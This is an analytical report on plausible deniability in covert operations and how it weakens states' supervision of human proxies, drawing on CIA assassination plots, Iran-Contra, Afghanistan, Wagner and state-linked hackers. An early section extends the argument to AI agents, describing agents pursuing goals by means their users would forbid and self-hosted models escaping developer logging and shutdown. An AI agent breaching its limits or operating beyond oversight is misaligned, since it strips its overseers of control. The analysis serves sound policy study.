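# Deniability and the supervision of proxies and AI agents in covert operations

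## What does it mean for a state to act deniably?

In a covert operation, a state tries to change something abroad while hiding its role. The effects are often visible: a pipeline burns, a forged letter appears in a newspaper, rebels turn up with new rifles. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, point out that states have done this for centuries, and that the term "covert action" came in with the professional intelligence services that grew up after the Second World War.

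The state that pays for, equips or directs such an operation is its sponsor. Sponsors often work through a proxy, meaning a person, group or firm outside the state's own forces that acts for the state against a rival. If someone exposes the proxy, the sponsor can still deny involvement. That denial is most credible when the sponsor has written little down, met the proxy rarely and asked few questions, but a sponsor that behaves like this may not have much control over what the proxy does. This is an old problem with human proxies, and it takes a new form with AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own, because a state could use them to run a covert cyber or influence operation.

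### Covert, clandestine and by proxy

Pasquale and Johnson (2019), in *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument*, distinguish covert operations, which conceal the actor, from clandestine ones, which conceal the action. A phone tap is clandestine, since it is of little use once the target knows about it. According to a 2015 US Army glossary quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a special operation can be both. The raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011 came close to being purely covert. Pasquale and Johnson think it plausible that, if a helicopter had not crashed, the team could have left without revealing that the United States had sent it. The neighbours would have known that somebody had attacked the house, but they could not have proved who.

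US law defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly" (DeVine 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). The definition excludes intelligence gathering, ordinary law enforcement and "traditional military activities", so soldiers can do secret work that looks much the same and report it to different committees of Congress. The "or" in the quoted phrase matters because a state's role can be apparent to everyone while the state still refuses to acknowledge it, and Cormac and Aldrich think that many famous covert operations ended up this way.

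Scholars of proxy war have argued for decades about how to define it. Rauta (2021), in *Framers, founders, and reformers*, finds that they now agree on three core points: a third party does the fighting with outside support, the support is an indirect way of intervening, and the relationship between the parties is what matters. Many of them start from Deutsch's 1964 definition, in which two foreign powers fight on the soil of a third country in a conflict "disguised" as that country's internal affair. Hiding the sponsor was therefore part of the idea early on. Deutsch's definition is too narrow for this report, because a criminal hacking group that breaks into a rival's ministry on a state's behalf is also a proxy, even though no third country or war is involved.

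Using a proxy and acting covertly are separate choices. A state can arm a proxy openly, and it can send its own officers on a covert operation. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, received first covert and then open support. According to Pasquale and Johnson, the CIA reportedly backed it in secret in the early 1990s, and the State Department and the Pentagon were free to support it publicly after the US Congress made regime change in Iraq an open aim in 1998.

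### Where the phrase comes from

Cormac and Aldrich trace plausible deniability in its classic form to a single American directive, NSC 10/2 of June 1948. The National Security Council (NSC), the president's committee for foreign and defence policy, had already given the new CIA the job of "psychological warfare" the previous December. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, a note by the department's historians, the council chose the CIA partly because the agency controlled unvouchered funds, money it could spend without the usual paperwork, which reduced the risk of exposure in Washington. The council was concerned about what people at home might find out, as well as about Moscow.

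NSC 10/2 widened the CIA's job to "covert" operations, which included propaganda, economic warfare, sabotage and help for guerrillas and underground resistance movements, but not espionage or open combat by recognised military forces. The directive required the CIA to plan and carry out these operations so that outsiders would see no sign of American responsibility and, if someone uncovered them, "the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The National Security Council (1955) kept this requirement in a later directive, NSC 5412/2.

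The second half of that wording is the important half, because it concerns what the government can still say if secrecy fails. Plausible deniability is the ability to deny responsibility for an act in a way that the evidence does not refute. Planning and running an operation creates that evidence, so a state that wants to deny the operation later has to think about the denial from the start.

Officials were already arguing over who would supervise these operations before the directive existed. In December 1947 the CIA's deputy director, Edwin Wright, wrote that the pattern of the agency's work "will not permit supervision of these activities by other agencies" if it was to stay efficient and secure. George Kennan, who ran policy planning at the State Department, took the opposite view the following June. He held that if the government conducted such operations at all, it had to do so "under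 the intimate direction and control of this Department". Historians at the U.S. State Department had trouble reconstructing this dispute because so few papers survive. Many early records seem to have disappeared, and the historians think it possible that in many instances officials deliberately kept the written record to a minimum.

### Denying to whom?

Cormac and Aldrich note that writers use "plausible deniability" to mean two different things. Some mean that a state can deny its involvement to other states. Others mean that senior officials, and ultimately the president or prime minister, can deny that they personally knew. This report calls the first kind deniability abroad. It hides the state's role from rivals and foreign publics. The second kind, deniability at the top, keeps anyone from proving that leaders knew what their subordinates did. Gregory Treverton, who worked for the Senate's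 first intelligence committee, described early American covert action as designed to provide both. The government should be able to argue plausibly that it was not involved, and if that failed, that at least the president was not.

A state can lose deniability abroad through evidence that ties it to the operation, such as payments, equipment or meetings with the proxy. Its leader can lose deniability at the top through evidence that ties them to the decision, such as a signature or the minutes of a briefing. A president who signs a detailed order and locks it in a safe has given up deniability at the top, but has lost none abroad as long as the order stays secret. Conversely, the whole world may be certain that a state was responsible while nobody can show that its leader knew.

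The audience for a denial also matters. A rival government has its own spies, may already know the truth, and can retaliate without proof that would hold up in court. The public and the legislature at home decide on votes and budgets, and they may object to an operation that the rival discovered long ago. A court requires proof that meets a legal standard. Attribution means establishing who is responsible, as a matter of fact or of law, and the same evidence can be enough for an intelligence analyst but useless to a judge. In the mathematical model of Joseph and Malis (2026), a government can reach its goal openly or secretly. The audience finds secret methods more objectionable than open ones and wants to prevent them, but has only some chance of observing them.

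British officials were franker than the Americans about how much a denial had to achieve. In a 1964 paper quoted by Cormac and Aldrich, a government committee called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain was involved even in the worst case, and "deniable" if there was some evidence of official involvement but ministers still thought it politically feasible to deny that involvement in the House of Commons or at the United Nations. Only untraceable operations clearly meet the definition of plausible deniability given above, and Cormac and Aldrich doubt that many large operations ever met it.

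Most definitions of deniability omit how long a denial has to last. Cormac and Aldrich cite a British cabinet secretary who complained after the Second World War that peacetime operations had to remain deniable for far longer than wartime ones, which only had to stay secret for a while to protect the agents. This duration matters for paperwork because a memo that is harmless during a six-month operation can still discredit a denial twenty years later.

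### Supervision, and why it is hard

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to do your work the principal-agent problem. The principal is whoever wants the job done, and the agent, in this older sense of the word, is whoever does it, such as a plumber. The principal cannot see everything the agent does, and the agent's aims only partly overlap with the principal's. Inspections cost money, so the principal usually settles for knowing less than it would like.

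A sponsor and its proxy fit this pattern well. The sponsor may want to tie down a rival's army, while the militia it pays wants to rule a valley. Pasquale and Johnson repeat a reported example from Iraq but do not vouch for its details. The CIA hired a public relations company, the company funded the exile leader Ahmed Chalabi, and Chalabi raised a militia of about 1,000 men. He planned to attack the Iraqi army in March 1995, and a CIA officer reportedly advised him to call it off because the plot had leaked and no American backup would come. Chalabi went ahead, and the attack failed.

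Supervision is the sponsor's own response to this problem, and it has four parts. The sponsor gives instructions about what the agent should and must not do. It monitors the agent by asking for reports, sending observers or checking results. It keeps records so that others can later reconstruct who decided what and where the money went. Finally, it can stop the operation, for example by cutting off pay or ammunition. A sponsor can be strong in one part and weak in another. The Church Committee, the Senate committee that investigated American intelligence in 1975, observed that procedures for authorising covert operations had not always been clear and tidy. It later estimated, according to the U.S. State Department, that the White House group responsible for approving covert operations had individually reviewed only 14 percent of the several thousand projects the CIA had undertaken since 1961.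 The rest were low-risk, low-cost projects, so the figure does not mean that 86 percent of the important decisions escaped review.

Each part of supervision can also leave evidence. A written order can be traced to its author, an observer who visits a training camp may be photographed there, and a cut in pay proves that there was pay. An ordinary business that monitors more closely only has to pay the inspector's wage, but a sponsor that wants to deny the whole arrangement also risks creating proof of it.

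Unlike supervision, oversight is done by people outside the sponsor's chain of command, such as a legislature, a court or an inspector, who review what the sponsor did. Until 1974, as DeVine notes, no American statute required the president to tell Congress about covert operations. Congress then barred spending on them unless the president first issued a "finding", a formal statement that the operation was important to national security. A service may closely supervise a proxy that parliament knows nothing about, or barely watch one that parliament has every legal right to ask about. Oversight still depends on supervision, because overseers mostly work from what supervisors wrote down.

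### When the agent is an AI system

An AI model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or other output. An AI agent is an AI system that somebody has given a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and that chooses its own steps. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next one, sometimes for hours, without a person approving each move. Older attack software mostly follows steps that its author fixed in advance. An AI agent can do something its user never thought of, which is why it is worth comparing to a proxy. It doesn't have the ambition to rule territory that a proxy might have, but it can still pursue its goal by means its user would have forbidden. A control incident is a significant act by an agent that breaches its limits and that nobody instructed.

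Where an AI model runs determines who besides its user can monitor it. A developer-hosted model runs on computers controlled by the company that built it, and the company can log the user's requests, refuse them or close the account. A state that uses such a model from another company therefore leaves a record with that company and gives it the power to cut the operation off. A self-hosted model runs on the user's own computers, so no outside developer sees how it is used. The user may have trained the model or downloaded one whose developer published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A state with a self-hosted model avoids both the outside record and the risk of being cut off by a developer, and it decides which logs to keep.

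### The argument as a chain

Put together, the case for worrying about deniable AI operations runs as follows:

1. States sometimes want to be able to deny an operation, abroad, at the top or both.
2. Supervision leaves evidence that could refute the denial.
3. So a sponsor that wants to deny an operation supervises it less than it otherwise would.
4. Agents under loose supervision do things that their sponsor does not want.
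5. The same holds when the agent is an AI system.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. The most doubtful is the step from "supervision leaves evidence" to "so they supervise less". Joseph and Malis (2025) report that a substantial body of research describes governments as protecting their deniability by avoiding direct evidence of involvement, which supports this step. But they also argue that a government can instead take some open action that would explain the result, and let the audience believe that the open action caused it. A government could also keep full records and guard them well. A sponsor with options like these can deny an operation and still watch it closely. Extending the argument to AI systems requires a further assumption, that watching a program exposes a state about as much as watching a militia does. That assumption could be wrong in either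 direction, since software can log its own actions with almost no effort, but a complete log is very thorough evidence if it leaks.

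## How does the wish to deny involvement loosen supervision of human proxies?

The argument above depends heavily on its third step, that a sponsor which wants to deny an operation will supervise it less. This is easiest to check where investigators later gained access to documents and witnesses, mostly in the United States. The known cases suggest four ways the wish for deniability can weaken supervision: officials give vague orders and keep few records; subordinates keep their leaders uninformed; an intermediary takes over control of the proxy; or the sponsor uses a proxy that has no formal place in its chain of command.

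Loose supervision can have causes other than the wish to deny involvement. Monitoring costs money, wars happen far away, and some intermediaries refuse to let anyone look. It therefore helps to ask in each case whether the sponsor could reasonably have supervised the operation. If an official could have asked a question or written an order and chose not to, he avoided supervision on purpose. If the proxy would have ignored the order anyway, supervision was impossible by then. But a sponsor can also deliberately pick a proxy it cannot command, since such a proxy is easy to disown.

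### Vague orders and missing records

In 1975 the Church Committee investigated whether American officials had plotted to kill foreign leaders. The committee heard more than 75 witnesses, whose sworn testimony fills over 8,000 pages, according to the U.S. Senate's full report. The committee's *Findings and Conclusions* state firmly that officials plotted to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba, the first prime minister of the independent Congo. Even so, the senators could not say whether any president had ordered either man killed.

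The Lumumba case shows how the source of an order can become unclear as it passes down the chain of command. In the summer of 1960, the Eisenhower administration feared that Lumumba would let the Soviet Union into the Congo. The National Security Council discussed him on 18 August. One staff member at the meeting later testified that he had understood the president to order an assassination. Others who were there remembered no such order, and the council's records don't settle whether he gave one.

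A week later the president's national security assistant, Gordon Gray, told the Special Group, the committee that approved covert operations, that the president had "extremely strong feelings on the necessity for very straightforward action". The group agreed that it would not necessarily rule out "consideration" of any activity that might help get rid of Lumumba. The next day the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, cabled his station officer in the Congolese capital that Lumumba's "removal" was seen in "high quarters" as "an urgent and prime objective". Dulles let the officer spend up to $100,000 on crash programmes if he could not consult headquarters. The officer could also act on his own authority if the ambassador preferred not to be consulted and time was short.

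Read literally, the cable could mean removing Lumumba from office. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations, testified that he took it as a roundabout way of saying that the president wanted Lumumba dead. Bissell had a CIA scientist, Joseph Scheider, prepare poison, and Scheider carried it to the Congo in September. The station officer recalled Scheider telling him that Eisenhower had ordered the killing. Scheider believed this only because of his conversations with Bissell and with Bronson Tweedy, the head of the CIA's Africa Division. Tweedy had never checked Bissell's authority either, and testified that it was up to Bissell "to bloody well know what he was empowered to tell me to do".

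Tweedy and Scheider also remembered the limits of the mission differently. Tweedy thought the station officer had to get a policy decision from headquarters before trying to kill anyone, but Scheider recalled no such explicit requirement. Nobody used the poison. Congolese rivals killed Lumumba early in 1961, and the U.S. Senate report finds no sign that the United States had a part in the killing. The senators thought it a reasonable inference that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but they did not make it a finding because too many witnesses and documents suggested otherwise.

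Officials also spoke ambiguously about the plots against Castro, in which the CIA worked with American gangsters from 1960. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles as director, wrote in 1967 that phrases like "dispose of Castro" and "knock off Castro" had always meant overthrowing the Cuban government. Richard Helms, who ran covert operations under McCone, had taken them as permission to kill. Bissell and a colleague said they had told Dulles about the gangster plot "circumlocutiously", and Bissell assumed that Dulles would have told the presidents the same way. He said officials had to talk like this to preserve deniability at the top. The Church Committee considered the idea absurd, because the listener has to understand the plan well enough to approve it, yet be able to claim later that he didn't understand it.

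An unwritten approval is also hard to cancel. When McCone took over as director in 1961, neither Helms nor William Harvey, who was by then running the gangster plot, asked him about it. They argued that Dulles had already approved it. The Church Committee called this "floating" authority. McCone had no signed, dated order to read and possibly revoke.

It is unclear how much of this was due to deniability. The Church Committee could not determine whether a president had given the order and successfully hidden it, or whether the system of authorisation was so poor that the CIA could plot a murder without an order. Both would leave the same muddled record. This is a general problem with evidence on the subject, because the better a denial works, the harder it is to learn whether the wish to deny caused the muddle.

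There were other causes. Some officials may simply have disliked saying "murder" aloud. Pressure from above was intense, and Bissell testified that someone had ordered him to "get off your ass about Cuba". Vague language did not always lead to the same result. Helms said President Nixon pressed him just as hard in 1970 to keep Salvador Allende from taking office in Chile. He said he did not read this as permission to assassinate anyone, because he had already decided against "any of that business" while he was director. So in practice, a vague order left the decision to whoever received it.

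Deniability may not explain all of the loose supervision, because the same government supervised another covert operation closely. In 1962, the special committee in charge of Operation Mongoose, a programme of sabotage and propaganda against Cuba, demanded plans in what one participant called "nauseating detail". Harvey reported to that committee but avoided its supervision of the assassination plot by leaving the plot out of his reports. He later explained that nobody would raise such a sensitive matter in so large a group.

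The wish to deny involvement can explain why no one wrote an order to kill Castro, but it's a poor explanation for the lack of a written ban on assassination, since a government would be happy for a ban to leak. The CIA had no such ban until Helms issued one in 1972. In May 1961 Attorney General Robert Kennedy received information that the CIA was using the gangster Sam Giancana against Castro, and the senators found no evidence that he asked what for. A year later CIA officials told him about an earlier attempt on Castro's life. By their account he was annoyed that they had not consulted him, but he didn't tell them never to do it again. McCone objected when assassination came up at a meeting in August 1962, but Harvey may have come away unsure whether McCone objected to killing Castro or to putting it in writing.

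The paper trail was also more complete than one would expect under the doctrine. The senators found more documents from the time than they had expected, including the Dulles cable, and these are why the Lumumba story can be told in such detail. But in 1967, after having the CIA's inspector general study the assassination allegations, Helms ordered the working papers destroyed because they were so sensitive. In fairness to him, the U.S. Senate report points out that he had also asked for the study and kept the finished version.

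### Leaders who do not know

Vague language leaves a leader half informed, but a subordinate can also tell the leader nothing, as one did in the Iran-Contra affair. In 1985 and 1986, President Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the National Security Council staff, and others diverted part of the proceeds to the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government.

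North's superior was John Poindexter, the national security adviser from December 1985. Poindexter told Congress in 1987 that he had deliberately kept the diversion from Reagan so that the president could deny knowing about it. Reagan's account fits this. In written answers summarised by the Office of the Independent Counsel, the prosecutor's office that investigated the affair, he stated that he had not monitored the details of the arms sales and had not authorised any profits from them. If both men told the truth, Poindexter made a decision that belonged to the president, and the only person who could have overruled him did not know about it. But Poindexter's testimony also protected Reagan, and a loyal aide who had told the president everything might have testified the same way. A jury convicted Poindexter on five counts, but according to the National Archives an appeals panel later vacated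 all five convictions.

Reagan did know about the arms sales. In November 1985 the United States helped Israel ship American-made HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran. The CIA had taken part without the formal presidential finding that the law required, and it wanted one after the fact. *Paul B. Thompson*, the Office of the Independent Counsel's chapter on Poindexter's military assistant, cites Poindexter's account that Reagan signed one on 5 December. Reagan signed two broader findings in January 1986. Officials thought all three so sensitive that they did not send copies to the State Department, the Defense Department or the CIA through the usual channels. The originals were kept in one envelope, which was in Thompson's safe for most of 1986.

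The affair became public in November 1986. On 21 November the attorney general, Edwin Meese, told Poindexter that he was sending people to look through the files. Thompson brought in the envelope that afternoon and said, as Poindexter remembered it, "They'll have a field day with this." The December finding made the whole initiative look like a plain trade of arms for hostages, as the press was already calling it. In testimony on Brown University's website, Poindexter said he tore up the finding to spare the president political embarrassment. He added that Reagan "certainly did not" authorise this, and that protecting the president in this way was part of a staff's job.

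Tearing up the finding damaged oversight, since Meese's people and later Congress could no longer read the document, but it happened a year too late to affect how anyone supervised the missile shipment. The handling of the findings during 1986 affected supervision more directly, because officials at the State and Defense departments who might have objected to the terms of the sales didn't have those terms in their files.

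Keeping so few written records also hurt the people the practice was supposed to protect. Poindexter testified that by November 1986 memories of the previous year were "very dim" and his staff did not think they had much in writing. Secretary of State George Shultz remembered hearing at the time that the cargo was missiles, but officials at the CIA and the National Security Council maintained that the government had found out only later. The administration was therefore defending an operation that its own senior members could not reconstruct. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported similar confusion over the torn finding. Poindexter testified that the president had signed it, Reagan said he did not recall doing so, and the White House asserted that he never had.

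Investigators learned as much as they did partly by luck. Poindexter's policy was to erase his computer messages. He told Congress that he had apparently done it "the right way" and that North apparently had not, so many old messages survived without either man knowing.

Deniability abroad explains little of this lapse in supervision, because the Iranians knew who was selling them missiles. The people who were not supposed to find out were mostly in Washington, where Congress had restricted aid to the contras and Reagan would have had to explain the sales after promising never to bargain with terrorists. Reagan's way of managing also mattered, since no foreign power prevented him from asking how the sales were going and what happened to the money. He chose not to ask and his adviser chose not to tell him, so both avoided supervision on purpose. The independent counsel, Lawrence Walsh, found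 no credible evidence that Reagan had broken a criminal statute. But Lardner and Pincus reported in the Washington Post that Walsh concluded the president had "set the stage" by encouraging his staff to free the hostages and arm the contras.

### Intermediaries who take over control

Poindexter and Harvey were employees whose superiors could have fired them. A sponsor has much less power over a foreign group with its own reasons to fight. The Church Committee's papers include a small, well-documented example from the Dominican Republic, where local dissidents wanted to get rid of the dictator Rafael Trujillo.

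American officials gave Dominican dissidents three pistols and three carbines, and some of those officials knew that the group meant to kill Rafael Trujillo. The CIA asked the State Department's representative in the country not to tell his department about the carbines. He complied, and for several weeks neither the State Department nor the White House knew about them. After the CIA's invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs failed in April 1961, Washington no longer wanted to risk another crisis in the Caribbean. It refused to hand over machine guns, and CIA headquarters told its people to have the dissidents "turn off" the assassination. The dissidents answered that the assassination was their own affair and that they would not call it off to suit the United States, and they shot Trujillo at the end of May.

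The wish to deny involvement explains why so few officials in Washington knew about the carbines, but not why the dissidents refused to stop. They had wanted Trujillo dead all along, and Washington's only leverage was a handful of guns that it had already delivered. Washington faced a similar problem two years later in South Vietnam, where it was openly paying for a war and had thousands of military advisers. When a group of generals prepared to overthrow President Ngo Dinh Diem in October 1963, Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge cabled that he was unable to halt them. Washington replied that it could not accept that it had "no power to delay or discourage a coup", and the coup took place three days later. The Church Committee concluded that American officials had exaggerated notions of how far they could control such groups, which was true whether or not the American role was secret.

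American aid to the Afghan mujahideen, who fought the Soviet occupation in the 1980s, raised the same difficulty on a far larger scale. The CIA bought weapons and delivered them to Pakistan. Pakistan's military intelligence service, the Inter-Services Intelligence directorate (ISI), stored the weapons, trained fighters, and decided how much each of the Afghan parties based in Pakistan would receive. The ISI favoured Islamist parties, especially Gulbuddin Hekmatyar's. The party leaders then supplied commanders inside Afghanistan. The CIA knew what it had shipped, but it depended heavily on the ISI to learn who had received it, and it had trouble telling how much the middlemen kept or sold.

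The wish to deny involvement influenced what the CIA bought. For years it preferred weapons of Soviet design, from suppliers such as China and Egypt, because the Afghans could plausibly have captured them from Soviet troops. That changed in 1986, when the United States began to supply the Stinger, an American shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. By then the disguise fooled few people. Cormac and Aldrich describe the operation as implausibly deniable, since Reagan was openly hinting at American help and senators were touring the Afghan border. The British government found some exposure useful. Its foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that Britain's foreign intelligence service was sending arms, because a denial would have eased the pressure on Moscow to seek a political settlement.

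This change in policy allows a rough test. If Washington had left distribution to the ISI mainly to hide its own role, it should have taken back control once that role was obvious. Instead, the ISI went on distributing the weapons, including Stingers, and in the 1990s the CIA was offering money to buy back missiles still in Afghan hands. Pakistan's own demands explain the arrangement better. Pakistan controlled the supply route, risked Soviet retaliation and cared a great deal about who would rule in Kabul afterwards. Its president, Zia ul-Haq, insisted that the weapons pass through the ISI. Deniability still played an indirect part, but it was Pakistan's as much as Washington's. Pakistan officially denied its role in the war, and Americans handing out rifles in the border camps would have made that harder.

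The lack of supervision was probably partly a choice and partly unavoidable. Close monitoring inside Afghanistan was out of reach because of the war and because few American officers could travel there or speak the languages. In Pakistan, the United States might have bargained for a say in which parties got the weapons, but that would have risked its best route into Afghanistan, and Washington had little reason to take that risk as long as the Soviet army was suffering.

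### A proxy with no formal place in the chain of command

Pakistan's service was part of a government, but the Wagner Group, a mercenary company that Russia used for years, officially had no connection with the state. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to President Vladimir Putin, ran the company. Russian law forbids mercenary work, so the government could truthfully say that its records listed no such unit.

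In February 2018 a battalion of about 500 men, including Wagner fighters, attacked an American special forces outpost in eastern Syria. *Negotiating [Im]plausible Deniability* (Atwell, Portzer and McCurdy, 2021) describes a four-hour firefight and hundreds of casualties. A Kremlin spokesman said the government had data only on Russia's own forces, not on other Russians who might be in Syria. In Libya, a United Nations report identified Russians among the foreign fighters. Putin similarly said that the fighters there did not represent Moscow or receive state pay.

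Atwell and colleagues argue that a state which hands fighting to a force it doesn't want to control directly weakens its own command and loses some of its ability to limit escalation. An army can court-martial or reassign an officer who disobeys, but a sponsor that claims to have nothing to do with the force must rely on money, supplies, threats and personal loyalty. The attack in Syria, in which mercenaries fired on the troops of a nuclear power, may show command failing in this way. The arrangement may also have worked as intended, if someone in Moscow approved the attack and the government then used Wagner's status to deny responsibility. It is hard to tell which from outside Russia, for the same reason that the American senators could not establish who was responsible for the Lumumba plot.

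The denials did not have to convince the Pentagon. Atwell and colleagues point out that targeted governments often have the intelligence to identify who is behind such an attack. The ambiguity affects the public, which loses interest when the facts are in dispute, leaving both governments freer to avoid a larger fight. A sponsor can therefore gain from keeping a force informal even when its main rival isn't fooled, and has a continuing reason not to bring it under proper command.

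After Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Wagner grew to tens of thousands of fighters, many of them recruited from prisons, and Prigozhin publicly admitted that he had founded it. He also began to accuse the defence minister publicly of withholding ammunition. In June 2023 the ministry told all volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have finally put Wagner under formal command. Prigozhin refused. On 23 and 24 June his men seized the army's headrquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. He called off the advance after a day. Putin then said that the state had fully funded Wagner and had paid its fighters more than 86 billion roubles, about a billion dollars, in the year to May 2023.

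That figure covers a different war and later years, so it doesn't strictly contradict what Putin said about Libya. It does show that the Russian state kept records of its payments to Wagner and could have cut them off. The state could therefore partly monitor Wagner and had a strong means of stopping the operation, but it lacked a reliable way to give instructions. The mutiny is a clear case of blowback, meaning harm to a sponsor from a force it supported.

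Deniability explains well why Wagner was first kept outside the army, but it explains the 2023 mutiny less well. By then Wagner was fighting openly and the state no longer denied its involvement. Prigozhin had power because the army needed his infantry, and his feud with the defence minister was about ammunition, credit and control of a large business. The old informality still mattered because it had let him build a force that was loyal to him and had never answered to the ministry. Moscow had deliberately kept its distance in the early years, when closer command would have been fairly easy. When it finally tried to impose that command, it set off the revolt.

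### Hackers who also work for themselves

States that use private hackers face a less conspicuous version of the problem. Security researchers gave the name APT41 to a Chinese group that appeared to spy for the state and steal for its own profit. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a hacking group that runs long campaigns against chosen targets.) In 2020 American prosecutors charged five Chinese men over intrusions at more than 100 companies and other organisations. They alleged that some of the men also broke into video game companies and sold the virtual goods they took. The five stayed out of reach of American courts, so these remain allegations.

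If the allegations are right, the state was working with people who also ran a criminal business, and it did not stop them. It almost certainly could have, because the men lived in China, where the police could easily reach them. Distance and danger therefore do not excuse loose supervision here, as they partly do in Afghanistan. The wish to deny involvement may explain this tolerance, since a group that also robs game companies looks like an ordinary gang. But two other explanations fit equally well. A contractor who earns money on the side will work for less, and a security service may not care what happens to foreign companies as long as it gets its intelligence.

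William Akoto, a political scientist, gives similar weight to practical motives in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars*. States hire outside hackers partly for skills and tools that their own agencies lack or would find too expensive to develop. Using outsiders also lets a state hide how good its own hackers are, which is a reason for secrecy but not for loose supervision. Akoto notes that when prosecutors bring charges, they typically charge the individuals or organisation directly involved, and the state behind them can keep denying its part.

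He also finds that sponsors manage their hackers very differently. The United States works through defence contractors and strictly controls their targets and methods. Iran and Syria give their hackers material and ideological support but keep more distance from the operations. Russia often gives no direct guidance. His categories are rough. For instance, he counts Fancy Bear as a proxy affiliated with Russian military intelligence, although in 2018 American prosecutors charged serving officers of that service with the hacking he describes. But if the comparison is roughly right, using private hackers does not by itself require loose supervision, because a sponsor can control its contractors closely and still keep others uncertain about what they do.

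At the far end of this range, the Irregular Warfare Initiative article describes Russian hackers whose only link to the state may be that the authorities leave them alone. Akoto suggests that some of them might be proxies without knowing it. Such a state issues no instructions and receives no reports, so it has almost nothing to hide. It keeps one part of supervision, the ability to shut the hackers down by enforcing its own criminal law.

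## How good is the evidence that deniability causes loose supervision?

The cases above come mostly from operations that went wrong and were then investigated. They show that the wish to deny can loosen supervision, but not how often it does, because nobody investigates a well-run covert operation that stays secret. Researchers have tried to get around this gap by counting militias across many countries and by running survey experiments. Most of this work is about why states use proxies and whether doing so protects those states. Far fewer researchers have studied whether a state that wants to deny an operation also watches it less closely.

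### Informal militias and foreign aid

The best statistical evidence that governments use outsiders to escape blame is about domestic militias. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2015), in *Governments, Informal Links to Militias, and Accountability*, used a database of armed groups that worked with governments between 1981 and 2007. They counted 218 informal ties, meaning ones the government did not officially acknowledge, in over 60 countries. These militias attacked opponents and civilians inside the country, so they aren't quite the same as proxies used against a foreign rival, but the possible motives for using them are similar.

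Carey and colleagues compared two explanations for why governments use informal militias. The first is that a government facing riots or a civil war wants cheap extra fighters who know the area. The second is that the government wants the violence but not the punishment for it. If the second is right, informal militias should be most common where somebody could punish the government but has trouble seeing what it does. The researchers used aid from democracies as one measure of possible punishment, since democratic donors sometimes cut aid over human rights abuses. They used distance from the nearest democracy to measure how hard the country was to watch. They also looked at aid from autocracies as a check, because an autocratic donor is unlikely to mind repression.

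The analysis covered 3,270 observations, each of one country in one year, up to 2005. Countries were more likely to have informal militias if they received more aid from democracies, and less likely if they received more from autocracies. Weak democracies were three times as likely to have them as strong autocracies and 1.4 times as likely as strong democracies. For a weak democracy with civil violence, the estimated probability of an informal militia was about 20 percent if the country bordered a democracy and received no aid from democracies. The estimate rose to over 80 percent if the country was more than 1,500 kilometres from any democracy and received more such aid than three quarters of the sample, but this second estimate is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 50 to 90 percent.

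To check that their complicated model was not just fitting noise, Carey and colleagues estimated it on the years up to 2001 and used it to predict 2002 to 2005. They scored the predictions by the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The model with only the disorder explanation scored 0.10, and the model with both explanations scored 0.03.

This is good evidence that avoiding blame matters, but disorder matters too. On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, the disorder model (which also includes population and national income) scored 1038, the blame model alone scored 1123, and the best combined model scored 987. If a researcher had to pick one explanation, disorder would be the better choice. The database can also only include ties that somebody discovered, so it is missing the militias whose sponsors hid their ties best.

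### Other reasons to use a proxy

Even researchers who believe in the deniability motive list others. Carey and Mitchell (2016) note that militias often recruit locally and so know better than the army who the insurgents are. Governments can also mobilise them faster and deploy them more flexibly than soldiers or police, who have to work within a strict chain of command. Because close supervision is slow, this second advantage gives a government a reason to supervise loosely that has nothing to do with denial.

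The same goes for sponsors of foreign rebels. In *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, Salehyan argues that states back rebels to avoid the burdens of fighting another state directly, and lose some control over their own foreign policy in return. A state that funds rebels openly would lose that control too. In *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011) found that foreign support was more likely for moderately strong groups and for groups with a constituency in other countries. It was also more likely where states were rivals and where the government under attack had foreign backing. These findings fit a sponsor that simply wants a useful partner, whether or not it also wants secrecy.

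Researchers disagree most about hackers. In *Honing Cyber Attribution* (2016), Justin Canfil described the idea that states use sympathetic hackers to maintain "the illusion of plausible deniability". He noted that the idea came from research on rebels and terrorists and was gaining support among people who study cyber conflict. In *The Illogic of Plausible Deniability* (2022), he doubted that deniability explains why states outsource cyber operations.

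This doubt is reasonable. A state's own hackers can already conceal who they are, so a proxy only adds a second layer of concealment. That layer is even less useful if victims blame the state anyway. To get it, the sponsor has to work with a partner who may steal, boast or attack the wrong target.

Canfil also points to insourcing, where states bring cyber operations in-house. This is evidence that states hired outsiders mainly for their skills, which they no longer need once they have trained their own people. A state that hired outsiders mainly for deniability should keep using them even then, since its own staff are easier to tie to it.

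This evidence isn't decisive, however. States might have dropped proxies because victims got better at identifying sponsors and proxies no longer provided cover. In that case, deniability could still have been the original motive for using them. States might also have brought the work in-house because their proxies were too hard to control. And outsiders may be counting fewer proxies only because proxies have got better at hiding.

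Other writers still think deniability is central. Alexander Leslie, in the Journal of Intelligence, Conflict, and Warfare, calls ambiguity a deliberate feature of cyber operations that lets states outsource the risk and keep the benefit. In The Cipher Brief's *The Problem with Proxies*, Rob Dannenberg, a former head of security at Goldman Sachs, puts deniability first in a list that also includes low cost, the victim's lack of legal recourse, and the chance to build relationships for a future conflict. Both writers know the field, but they haven't tested their judgements against the alternatives.

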